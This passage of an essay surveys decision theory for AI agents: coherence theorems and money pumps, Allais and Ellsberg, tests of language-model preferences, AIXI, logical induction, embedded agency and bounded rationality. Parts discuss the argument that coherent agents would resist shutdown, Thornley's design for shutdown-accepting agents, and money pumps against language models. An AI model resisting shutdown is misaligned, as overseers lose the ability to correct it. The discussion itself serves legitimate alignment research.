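1. There are "coherence theorems", which prove that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts like an expected-utility maximiser.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
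3. Therefore they will act like expected-utility maximisers.

People who use this argument often add that such agents would tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown. Thornley denies the first premise. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage link axioms to utility functions but do not involve exploitation. Other theorems do involve exploitation but fall short in other ways. The complete class theorem, for example, concerns dominated policies but assumes completeness and transitivity.

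According to Bruno de Finetti's theorem on betting, as stated in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), an agent's probabilities obey the laws of probability if and only if nobody can construct a set of bets on which the agent is certain to lose. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.6 to the bus being late and 0.5 to its being on time, and will bet at those odds. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the bus is late and 50 cents for one worth a dollar if it is on time. Only one ticket pays out, so the agent loses 10 cents either way. The theorem concerns only beliefs, so an agent can avoid such losses and still have gaps in its preferences.

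Completeness needs a separate argument, and the simplest money pump for it is weak. The owner of the egg might swap it for the album, since neither is better, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, for the same reason. Making both swaps is a dominated strategy, but nothing forces the owner to make both. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, an owner who has given up the egg would refuse to take it back minus a dollar. If an agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming, the policy protects it from every money pump for completeness without requiring it to act against a preference.

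Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump in which the agent pays at the start to guard against its own arbitrary choices later. The argument depends on treating the egg as a sunk cost once the owner has given it up. Gustafsson accepts that it would fail if rationality required agents to keep to their plans whenever they had no preference against doing so, but sees nothing irrational in abandoning such a plan. Even if that is right, a designer who doesn't want a machine to lose money can build it to keep to its plans in such cases. The money pump is therefore better evidence that rationality requires completeness than that future machines will satisfy it.

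Critics replied that the title of Thornley's essay is wrong, because there are theorems linking consistent behaviour to avoiding self-defeating behaviour. Thornley answers that theorems in this looser sense don't establish the first premise. Another reply is that an exploiter can move an agent across the gaps in its preferences in whichever direction completes a cycle, since the agent doesn't object to either direction. This strategy works on an agent that forgets which options it has turned down, but not on one that follows Thornley's policy.

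The best reply is that an agent with this policy eventually behaves as if its preferences were complete. After swapping the egg for the album, it refuses the egg minus a dollar, as it would if it had considered the egg and the album equally good. An observer who saw only its later choices could describe them with a utility function. But the function would depend on which offers came first, so nobody could have used it to predict the agent's choices beforehand.

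At least one modest theorem of the disputed kind does exist. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, prove a result for a world without chance, in which the agent's values concern only the state at some final time. The result can't support the independence axiom because that world contains no gambles.

The dispute has practical consequences because Thornley hopes to use gaps in an agent's preferences to design machines that accept being shut down. An agent with no preference between running for a short time and a long time has no reason to give anything up to keep running.

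Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness. The money pumps for the full-strength axioms do, but the arguments against the academic's cycle and against the choices people make in the two best-known objections to independence do not.

### Continuity and independence

Continuity seldom matters in practice. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of death for the second bar. Continuity requires some risk of death to be small enough to accept. If the utilities are 2, 1 and −1,000,000, any risk below about one in a million is small enough. Gustafsson concedes that the argument for continuity is only almost a money pump. Someone who violates continuity in this way would pay a fixed sum to remove a risk arbitrarily close to zero, which seems foolish, but the payment does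 buy a slight reduction in risk.

Independence is more controversial, because many people violate it in a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais. People first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

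The second pair of options is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both sides. If nothing has a utility of 0, taking the certain million requires

0.11 × U($1m) > 0.10 × U($5m)

and taking the chance of $5 million in the second choice requires the opposite. No utility function fits both.

One defence of these choices is that getting nothing after turning down a certain million feels worse than getting nothing when that was always likely, so the two are different outcomes. Some people may feel this way, but if an agent could always redescribe its outcomes like this, no choice would ever violate any axiom. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, so the defence depends on whether it is rational to care about regret.

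### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) considered choices where, unlike in Allais's problem, people don't know all the probabilities. In one example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and a winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Winning balls | Lowest possible chance | Highest possible chance |
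|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 60 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet whose chances they know. If they were maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities, the preference for red over black would mean

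P(red) > P(black)

The other preference would mean P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives

P(black) > P(red)

The two conclusions contradict each other regardless of what anyone thinks is in the urn or how much they value $100. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because the second pair of bets differs from the first only in that both bets also pay out on yellow.

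Ellsberg called this behaviour "deliberate and orderly" rather than careless. In his view, many reasonable people don't wish to follow Savage's axioms in such cases.

An exploiter can still use a money pump against an agent with the common preferences. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that depends on both a coin toss and the urn. If the coin lands heads, the ticket wins on red or yellow, and if it lands tails, it wins on black. Its chance of winning is exactly one half, however many of the balls are black. After the toss, the exploiter will charge $2 to change the winning colors to black or yellow if the coin landed heads, or to red if it landed tails. The agent will accept in either case. But the changed ticket also has a chance of exactly one half, so the agent can foresee losing $2 for no benefit. If the exploiter offers at the start to go away for $1, the agent pays, though it could have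 kept the ticket for free by refusing every offer. Gustafsson gives the general form of this argument, which also works against the Allais choices.

The agent could escape by resolving at the start to refuse every offer and then doing so. Gustafsson objects that the agent would have to choose against its own preference once the coin has landed. This plan does require that, unlike Thornley's policy for gaps, so the agent needs some way to bind itself to it. A designer could provide one by fixing the agent's whole policy in advance.

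### Risk, uncertainty and small worlds

The economist Frank Knight had distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. Risk, in his sense, is chance that people can measure, by calculation or from records. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst but knows roughly what proportion will, and can treat the loss as a fixed cost. Under uncertainty, no such measurement is possible, as when someone starts a business unlike any before it. The bet on red involves risk, and the bet on black involves uncertainty as well. The distinction disappears in Savage's theory, because an agent that satisfies the axioms assigns a definite probability to every event.

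Savage meant the theory for "small worlds", in which the agent can list all the relevant states, acts and outcomes beforehand, and thought that even planning a picnic or playing chess was too large a problem to treat fully in this way. Ellsberg's urn has only three colours to consider, so the objection applies even to the kind of problem Savage had in mind. The theory is harder to apply in large worlds. On its first move in ARC-AGI-3, an agent doesn't know what the keys do, so it can't list the outcomes of pressing one, let alone give them probabilities. One theoretical answer is to start with a probability for every environment that a program could simulate, though no machine can compute the result.

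For cases like the urn, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989. The agent keeps a set C of probability distributions instead of one, works out each action's expected utility under all of them, and takes the action whose lowest figure is highest:

choose *a* to maximise min over P in C of Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here U(a, s) is the utility of taking action *a* when the state is *s*. If C contains every possible mixture of black and yellow and utility equals money, the bet on black is worth nothing, the bets on red and on "red or yellow" are each worth $33.33, and the bet on "black or yellow" is worth $66.67. An agent following the rule therefore chooses red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", which are the common choices.

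It also has considerable drawbacks, one of which is extreme caution. The agent values the bet on black no more than a ticket that can never win, so it would sell the bet for a cent. How cautious the agent is depends on what C contains, and the theory gives little guidance on choosing that. If C included only mixtures with at least 20 black balls, the bet on black would be worth $22.22.

Another drawback is that the agent may pay to remain ignorant. Suppose it has bet on "black or yellow", and someone will tell it whether the ball is yellow and then let it change its bet from black to red. If the ball is yellow, it has won either way. If not, the chance of red is at least one-third and the chance of black may be zero, so it changes to red. It can therefore foresee that hearing the answer would turn its bet into one on "red or yellow", which it values at $33.33 less, and it would pay up to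 that amount not to hear. An expected-utility maximiser may pay for information, as the tiger agent did, but it never pays to avoid free information that it could ignore.

Both theories have trouble with unknown probabilities. Assigning black a single probability of one third makes the agent consistent but treats a guess the same as a count of the balls. Maxmin keeps the two distinct but gives up some consistency. It can also give the agent a reason to avoid information, which is a serious drawback for a machine that learns by gathering it.

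### Whether language models satisfy the axioms

Developers train language models to predict text and to give answers that people or programs rate highly, without giving them a utility function over states of the world. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models have preferences that fit one anyway. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers asked each of 18 open and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

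To these frequencies they fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability that the language model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models got larger. The largest models had cyclic preferences over fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes, whereas random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of them. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some preferences were disturbing.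 For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The forced choice makes this weak evidence about completeness. A model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot report a gap, so Mazeika and colleagues instead counted a model as more complete when it chose more consistently. But an agent can have a gap and still break ties consistently. Thornley's test would be to improve one option slightly and see whether the choice changes. Combining the two orders also hides a bias towards whichever option comes first. A model that always answered "A" would appear exactly indifferent between the options in every pair. This bias can't explain the low rate of cycles among strong preferences, but it can distort the weak ones.

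In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested all four axioms and allowed models to answer "Indifferent". For continuity, they offered a choice between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, raised the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points, and checked whether the model switched only once. For independence, they checked whether mixing both options with the same third lottery reversed a preference. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. However, models were told to maximise money in the continuity and independence tests, so those tests measured whether a model could pursue a given goal more than whether it had coherent preferences of its own.

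One example suggests caution about models' stated preferences. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, a model wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't receive money and should therefore answer "Indifferent", but then it answered "$30".

Tak and colleagues also found that a small reasoning model, Qwen3, came close to maximising expected money when the probabilities were known, but strongly preferred a known 50% chance to an unknown one. This resembles the choices people commonly make with the urn. But a single such preference could mean only that the model estimated the unknown chance at below 50%. To show a conflict with Savage's axioms, the model would also have to avoid the opposite bet on the same unknown mixture.

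Other tests from 2026 also found high but imperfect consistency. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores between 0.957, for a small Qwen model, and a perfect 1.000, for OpenAI's frontier models and one large Llama model. The models did worst when a third option was added, which often changed how they compared the original two. A model whose comparisons change in this way has no fixed ranking that can be inferred from its choices, although the condition it fails is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence.

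Language models are less consistent in their moral choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave models 12 sets of short scenarios that varied in severity and order of presentation. Most choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles, but no model was transitive across all 12 sets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results of this kind change with the prompt, the subject and the version of the model. It recommends using them to diagnose a particular system rather than as evidence that the system has a stable utility function.

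The remaining inconsistencies can be costly. Andrews cites 2025 work by Chadwick and colleagues, who constructed both certain-loss bets and money pumps against language models. Andrews emphasises that removing the inconsistencies would not improve a model's aims, since a model can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible values and absurd beliefs. For example, the rate at which GPT-4o trades some lives for others would be no more acceptable if the model applied it consistently.

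There is some evidence that training for success also makes models more coherent. Andrews describes a 2025 experiment in which Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model only for accurate forecasts, not for consistency, and found that its probabilities still became harder to exploit. This supports the second premise of the coherence argument with respect to beliefs, but it is not evidence that training closes gaps in preferences, because a forecaster can be accurate without preferring any outcome to another.

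## Ideal agents that no machine can run

To use expected utility in an unfamiliar world, an agent needs a source of probabilities. In 2000, Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* gave a complete answer with AIXI, an agent that considers every environment a computer program could simulate. Hutter presented AIXI as the "most intelligent unbiased agent possible", but no machine can run it, and it later turned out to be much more biased than he had hoped.

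### How AIXI chooses

On each turn, AIXI acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI tries to maximise its total reward up to some last turn, *m*. It starts with no information about the environment except that some program could produce it.

AIXI's hypotheses are all the programs for a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. A program ℓ bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. This favours simple explanations without ruling out complicated ones. Ray Solomonoff proposed such weights in the 1960s for predicting sequences, and Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, extended them to an agent that acts. AIXI discards any program whose output disagrees with what the agent has observed, as Bayes' rule requires when hypotheses make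 definite predictions.

On turn *k*, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = arg max over aₖ of Σ … max over aₘ of Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

- aₖ is the action on turn *k*, and "arg max" picks the action with the highest value.
- oₖ and rₖ are the observation and reward that follow. Each sum before the square brackets runs over all the observations and rewards possible on that turn.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now until the last turn.
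- *q* is a program and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The last sum covers every program for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ, where U is the universal computer. These are the programs that reproduce the whole history so far and the future under consideration.

Maximums and sums alternate because the agent chooses its actions but not its percepts, and can base each later choice on what it has seen by then.

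Suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter has eight times the weight, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. The left button always gives a reward of 1. The right button always gives 0 if the short program is correct and 5 if the long one is. With one turn left, the right button has an expected reward of 5/9, so AIXI presses the left. With ten turns left, pressing the left button every time earns 10, but pressing the right once and then using whichever button is better has an expected total of 8/9 × 9 + 1/9 × 50, or about 13.6. AIXI therefore explores when this raises its expected total reward, without the random actions that practical learning programs use.

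*From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments with these weights. Shane Legg and Hutter later proposed this average as a measure of intelligence, so AIXI gets the top score by definition. It can still fail in a particular environment. Hutter imagines two worlds in which one first action leads irreversibly to heaven and the other to hell, with the actions swapped between the worlds. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in cannot be sure of doing well.

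### Why it is incomputable

To find the weights, a machine would have to run infinitely many programs. Some of them run forever without producing the next percept, and Turing proved that no general method can identify all such programs. The machine therefore could not always tell whether a program that has produced nothing so far will later produce an output that affects the weights.

Some uncomputable quantities are limit computable, meaning that a program can approximate them by revising its answer until it settles on the right one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that an ideal agent must at least be limit computable to be useful in guiding research, and prove that AIXI as usually defined is not. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value, which no finite calculation can confirm. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin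 of the best is limit computable if its value over an infinite future is also defined slightly differently. But the program that approximates this agent never indicates when its current answer is good enough.

Hutter's time-limited version, AIXItl, has a limit of *l* bits on the length of the programs it considers and *t* steps on their running time per turn. It works as follows:

1. Before acting, it checks every string of a set length, *p* bits, to see whether it is a proof that some program never overstates the reward it can expect.
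2. It keeps the programs with such proofs that are no longer than *l* bits.
3. On each turn, it runs all of these for up to *t* steps. Each proposes an action and claims an expected reward.
4. It takes the action with the highest claim.

Each turn takes time on the order of t × 2^l, and the preparation takes on the order of p² × 2^p. If programs can be up to 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, and each runs for a microsecond, one turn could take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years, roughly three million times the age of the universe. The preparation would take far longer, because the proofs are typically much longer than the programs.

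Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimate of its own reward is at least as high as that of any program within the limits whose estimates have a short enough proof. This result is limited because AIXItl may use 2^l times as much computation as the programs it is compared with, so it is not the best agent for a machine that has only *t* steps per turn. The comparison also leaves out programs that might act well but can't prove how well they will do. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) calls practical approximations a key area of interest. One approximation, which considers a much smaller class of environments, has learned to play a simple version of Pac-Man.

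### The choice of prior

A program that is short on one universal computer may be long on another, so AIXI's prior, its starting weights, depends on which computer the designer picks. The choice hardly matters for prediction, since changing the computer adds at most a constant number of errors. In 2003, Hutter thought that AIXI also depended only "slightly" on the choice.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of prior can be decisive. For any computable policy, however bad, they construct a prior that assigns half of its total weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward after the first deviation. An agent that always follows the policy never gets evidence against this hypothesis, because only deviating would test it.

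The ordinary prior gets a weight of ε/2, where ε is small. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent then assigns the punishment a probability of 1/(1 + ε), and deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, AIXI is 99% sure that disobedience leads to punishment, and will stick to the policy as long as it expects this to earn more than 0.01. If the task is to predict a sequence of bits and the policy gets only every third bit right, AIXI will still follow it, even though tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time.

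Measured by a prior other than its own, an AIXI agent's intelligence can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. There is also a prior by which a policy of doing nothing is almost perfectly intelligent. Leike and Hutter also show that every policy shares another of AIXI's supposed distinctions, that no agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This is because, for any policy, there is an environment that rewards it and punishes its rivals.

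"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" concludes that AIXI is a "relative theory", optimal only by the standard of its own prior. This undermines the claim that AIXI is unbiased and leaves it in much the same position as Savage's theory, which specifies how an agent should use its probabilities but not which ones to start with. A defender could reply that a computer built to favour one strange environment is unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring that short programs can translate to and from some reference computer still leaves the reference computer to be chosen. It might not exclude dogmatic priors either, since with ε at 0.01, ordinary programs need only about seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic computer.

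More exploration would help the agent escape a bad prior. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp explores enough for its average performance to approach the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a limit-computable agent based on it. But BayesExp has to try actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet this standard of average performance by falling into a trap it can't escape, because from then on it does as well as any agent could there.

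### Finite models can also be intractable

A designer can avoid AIXI's infinite list of programs by giving the agent a finite model, such as a POMDP (the kind used for the tiger problem), but exact answers may still take far too long to compute.

Complexity theorists usually call a problem tractable if it is in the class P, meaning that some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check. PP includes problems such as deciding whether most of the possible inputs to a logical formula make it true. PSPACE contains the problems a machine can solve with memory limited in the same way as time is for P, however long it takes. Researchers generally assume that NP, PP and PSPACE all contain problems outside P. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class.

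| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Planning with a full view of the state | P-complete |
| Always choosing the best action after one piece of evidence | Not in P, if P ≠ PP |
| Deciding whether any policy for a POMDP beats a given value, over a limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete |
| Planning in a POMDP with no limit on the number of steps | Undecidable: no program solves every case |

These results concern the hardest cases, and many particular problems, including the tiger problem, are easy. But even problems in the first row can take a long time to solve, because the time needed grows with the number of states, and a world described by thirty yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states.

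In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu (2026) proves that if P ≠ PP, no polynomial-time method always finds the best action after a single piece of evidence, unless the same action is best in every state. This holds even when there are only two possible signals. The result applies to agents that know how their evidence arises but have to work out what it implies. For example, a regulator may know every step of a drug trial without knowing how likely a given result would be if the drug were dangerous. In the tiger problem, the agent knew that its hearing was 85% accurate. If it had only a circuit diagram of its ears, in which 100 random bits affect what it hears, it might have to check about 10³⁰ cases to calculate that figure.

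Approximation doesn't necessarily help. Suppose an umbrella is worth 8 in rain and 6 in sunshine, and going without one is worth 2 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Someone who always takes the umbrella gets at least 60% of the best possible expected utility, whatever the forecast. Liu shows that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient deterministic method can guarantee more than this after every possible signal. If there aren't too many possible signals, simulating the evidence many times and learning from the samples works, but only with high probability and on average, so the agent may still choose badly after a rare signal.

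### Knowing every consequence

An agent can reduce its uncertainty about the tiger by listening, and it should be able to reduce its uncertainty about a long calculation by thinking. Standard probability theory cannot represent this second kind of uncertainty. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate the problem with the 87,653rd digit of π. If the digit is a 7, then that is a logical truth, which follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require an agent to be at least as sure of a conclusion as of a statement that implies it. A perfectly consistent agent must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. This assumption is called logical omniscience. It would also require anyone who knows the rules of chess to know whether White can force a win.

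Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker requirement. They treat an agent's probabilities as prices in a market that opens every day. A share in a mathematical statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. If the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader who buys a share every day risks a limited amount before the proof appears and gains 50 cents a day forever afterwards. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses are limited.

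A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit it. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to plan its trades for day *n* grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*. The criterion therefore protects an agent only from strategies that a reasonably fast program could carry out, whereas de Finetti's theorem rules out every set of bets on which the agent is certain to lose, however hard that set is to find.

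Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet the criterion. Each day, it combines a growing number of traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit. These prices exist because traders have to adjust their orders gradually as prices change. If a trader buys at one price and sells at another, there must be a price in between at which it does neither.

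If no efficient method can predict distant digits of π, the agent's probability that a particular one is a 7 approaches 10%. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the agent learns to give them high probabilities, often long before it could prove them. In the limit, its beliefs become fully consistent.

None of this guarantees good probabilities on any particular day. Someone could replace the first million days' prices with nonsense and the market would still meet the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can calculate, for every provable statement, how long its probability will take to reach, say, 99% and stay there. Such a program could be used to determine whether any given statement has a proof, which is known to be impossible. They call the algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it uses its resources inefficiently. It also doesn't choose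 actions or decide what to think about.

### Agents inside their own world

AIXI affects its environment only through its actions, and the environment affects it only through its percepts. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare such an agent to Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game on a screen, acts with a controller and can hold every possible game in his head. Their second character, Emmy, represents agents that AIXI does not model, such as people and robots. She is part of the world she wants to change and is made of the same materials.

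Real agents depend on their environment for resources, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the environment can also damage, manipulate or spy on them. AIXI can learn that some actions lead to low rewards. But its formula assumes that it will still be there to choose the best action on every later turn, so it cannot represent an event that changes how it chooses. Learning from experience may also come too late. Hutter describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops for good. He concludes that a robot needs some built-in ability to survive.

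An agent that is part of its world can't contain a complete copy of that world, because the copy would have to include the agent, along with its copy. So the agent can't consider the true world in full detail as one of its hypotheses. Its probabilities may swing back and forth forever, and its estimates may be badly wrong. AIXI's predictions would still be almost as good in the long run as those of any computable predictor, but the known guarantees for its actions assume that one of its hypotheses is true.

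Making an agent larger doesn't always bring its world within its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers a world that contains a second AIXI. No program can simulate AIXI, so that world is not among the first AIXI's hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant describe a partial remedy, the reflective oracle. This imaginary device answers questions about machines that use the same device, and answers at random where a definite answer would cause a contradiction. It lets agents reason about each other, but they still need unlimited computing power.

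Self-knowledge can also lead an agent to choose badly. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about how much money each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it finds such a proof and takes the $5.

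The reason is a statement, P: if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5, which would make the first half of P true. The agent wouldn't take the $10, so the second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement is true when its condition is false. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent's logical system can prove this. By Löb's theorem (1955), if a system can prove that a proof of a statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement itself. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5. An agent that uses probabilities has a similar difficulty. If it is certain that it won't take the $10, calculating what it would get by taking it means dividing by zero.

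*Embedded Agency* mainly surveys unsolved problems. Besides choice and world models, it covers how an agent could build a more capable successor that respects its goals, and how an agent could keep its own parts from working against each other. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already proposed an approach in which a designer outside the world selects the best program to put into it. Demski and Garrabrant object that an embedded agent can't step outside the universe to work out how to think. This objection matters for a theory of how such an agent should reason, but it matters less to an engineer, who can compare programs for a machine from outside it.

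### Whether an unreachable ideal is useful

Hutter defends AIXI by arguing that it reduces AI to a computational problem, because it defines the solution and leaves only the task of computing or approximating it. Demski and Garrabrant defend idealised models with the example of a programmer who complains that a theorist's model would take too long to run. The theorist replies that the model is meant to explain something that also matters in programs people can run. AIXI does explain some things in this way. In the two-button example, it shows why an agent should explore more when it has more turns left, which is also true for a small program that considers only two hypotheses.

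The defence is less convincing where the ideal leaves out what makes a problem hard. Hutter's own example is a message encrypted with the RSA system, which AIXI can read easily because the public key already contains all the information it needs. For a real machine, the whole difficulty is the time it takes to factor a large number. Similarly, AIXI gives more weight to a short program that takes a million years than to a slightly longer one that produces the same output in a second.

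More recent theory accounts for computation from the start. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, compares systems by their "grasp", the performance they can reach with different amounts of work when the information they receive is held fixed. One system has the better grasp if it can match everything the other achieves without doing more work. For example, a table of solved chess endings lets a program find the right move with little work, although a short program could have generated the whole table through a great deal of computation. Grasp is closer to what users of a real machine care about, but it depends on choices such as whether the table counts as part of the system. It also doesn't always rank two systems, because one may do better with a little work and the other with a lot.

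*From AGI to ASI* is more optimistic about AIXI as a guide to progress. It accepts that the approximations are still impractical, but argues that they suggest an agent's intelligence score can keep improving with more computation and data, given the right algorithms. That is reasonable for a fixed prior, though Leike and Hutter's result means that a different prior could rank the same agents differently. The argument also leaves open how to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. AIXI's formula doesn't account for the time needed to evaluate it, so it can't help a designer decide how long a slow machine should think before it acts.

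## Standards of rationality for agents with limited computation

The ideal theories of choice, from expected utility to AIXI, ignore the time an agent spends thinking. But a chess program loses when its clock runs out, even if it was a second away from finding the best move. Savage saw this difficulty in his own theory. In a 1967 remark quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he gave the example of a bet on a remote digit of π. The theory requires logical omniscience, so the bettor would have to know the digit even if computing it cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that no theory could allow for the cost of thinking without creating a paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

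### Five standards for one chess program

A chess program that runs on an ordinary computer and plays grandmasters under tournament rules could count as rational in at least five senses. Russell and Subramanian define four of them and discuss Simon's satisficing as a forerunner.

| Standard | What a rational agent does | Chess under a clock |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Always takes the action with the highest expected utility | Plays the best move in time, which no program can do |
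| Calculative rationality | Eventually computes what was the best action when it started | Finds the best move long after losing on time |
| Satisficing | Takes the first option that meets a preset standard | Plays the first move that looks good enough |
| Type II (metalevel) rationality | Chooses the best combination of computations and action | Examines exactly the lines that lead to the best move it can reach in time |
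| Bounded optimality | Runs the program that does best on its machine | Scores as well over many games as any program on that computer could |

A chess program that searches every line of play is calculatively rational, but Russell and Subramanian say it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. In their account, AI researchers mostly aimed for this standard and hoped to speed up their programs later. They think John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, was probably right in the early years to advise starting with what a machine could do in principle. But they suspect that calculatively rational programs are a poor starting point for building a program that plays well within the time allowed.

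Simon's satisficer examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches its aspiration level. A chess program might play the first move that seems to keep the position even. This can save a lot of time, but it doesn't guarantee a move before the clock runs out, because a losing position may have no acceptable move. The program would also miss a checkmate if an acceptable move came earlier in its list. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes someone looking for a hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, and has at least three stars and breakfast. This person passes up an excellent $100 room six miles away and books a barely satisfactory one at the top of the price range.

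Satisficing can be a sensible procedure without being a sensible standard of success. The philosopher Michael Slote imagined a home-seller who asks for a satisfactory price although she could get more with no extra delay or risk. Thorstad objects that it is hard to see how she can rationally turn down the extra money. The reason to satisfice is to save effort, so a chess program that has already found both a winning move and an acceptable one has no reason to play the acceptable one.

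The statistician I. J. Good defined type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Russell and Subramanian take this to mean that a chess program with a fixed time per move should run, out of all the sequences of search steps that finish in time, the one that leads to the best move. To pick that sequence, the program would have to compute which move each one leads to, which is often harder than choosing a move. Some short sequence will usually happen to end at the perfect move, so this standard is nearly as demanding as perfect rationality.

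### The regress, and how to avoid it

Good's standard also leads to a regress, which Thorstad sets out using the example of saving for retirement. For the chess program, it runs as follows:

1. The program has to choose a move.
2. Choosing a move takes time, so it also has to choose a method, such as how deeply to search.
3. Choosing a method takes time too, so it has to choose a way of choosing methods.
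4. The same applies at every further level, so there is no obvious place to stop.

Each level takes more thought than the one before, and the benefits soon shrink. The philosopher Jon Elster recommended stopping at some level and satisficing there. Thorstad replies that a satisficer still needs an aspiration level and an order in which to examine its options, and can deliberate about both. Other theorists have shown that the levels converge to a single problem that contains every possible deliberation, and hold that a rational agent takes the best option in it. But reaching that problem may take infinitely many levels, so it hardly resembles one that a real agent faces.

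Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by optimising programs instead of deliberations. They write L_M for the set of programs that machine M can run. The agent functions that the machine can produce in time are then

Feasible(M) = {f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M}

A perfectly rational agent has the function with the highest value V in the environments **E** that it might face, out of all possible functions:

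f_opt = arg max over all f of V(f, **E**)

In any environment that isn't trivial, f_opt is usually not in Feasible(M). A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program that its machine can run:

l_opt = arg max over l in L_M of V(l, M, **E**)

Here V(l, M, **E**) is the value of the agent function that program *l* produces on machine M.

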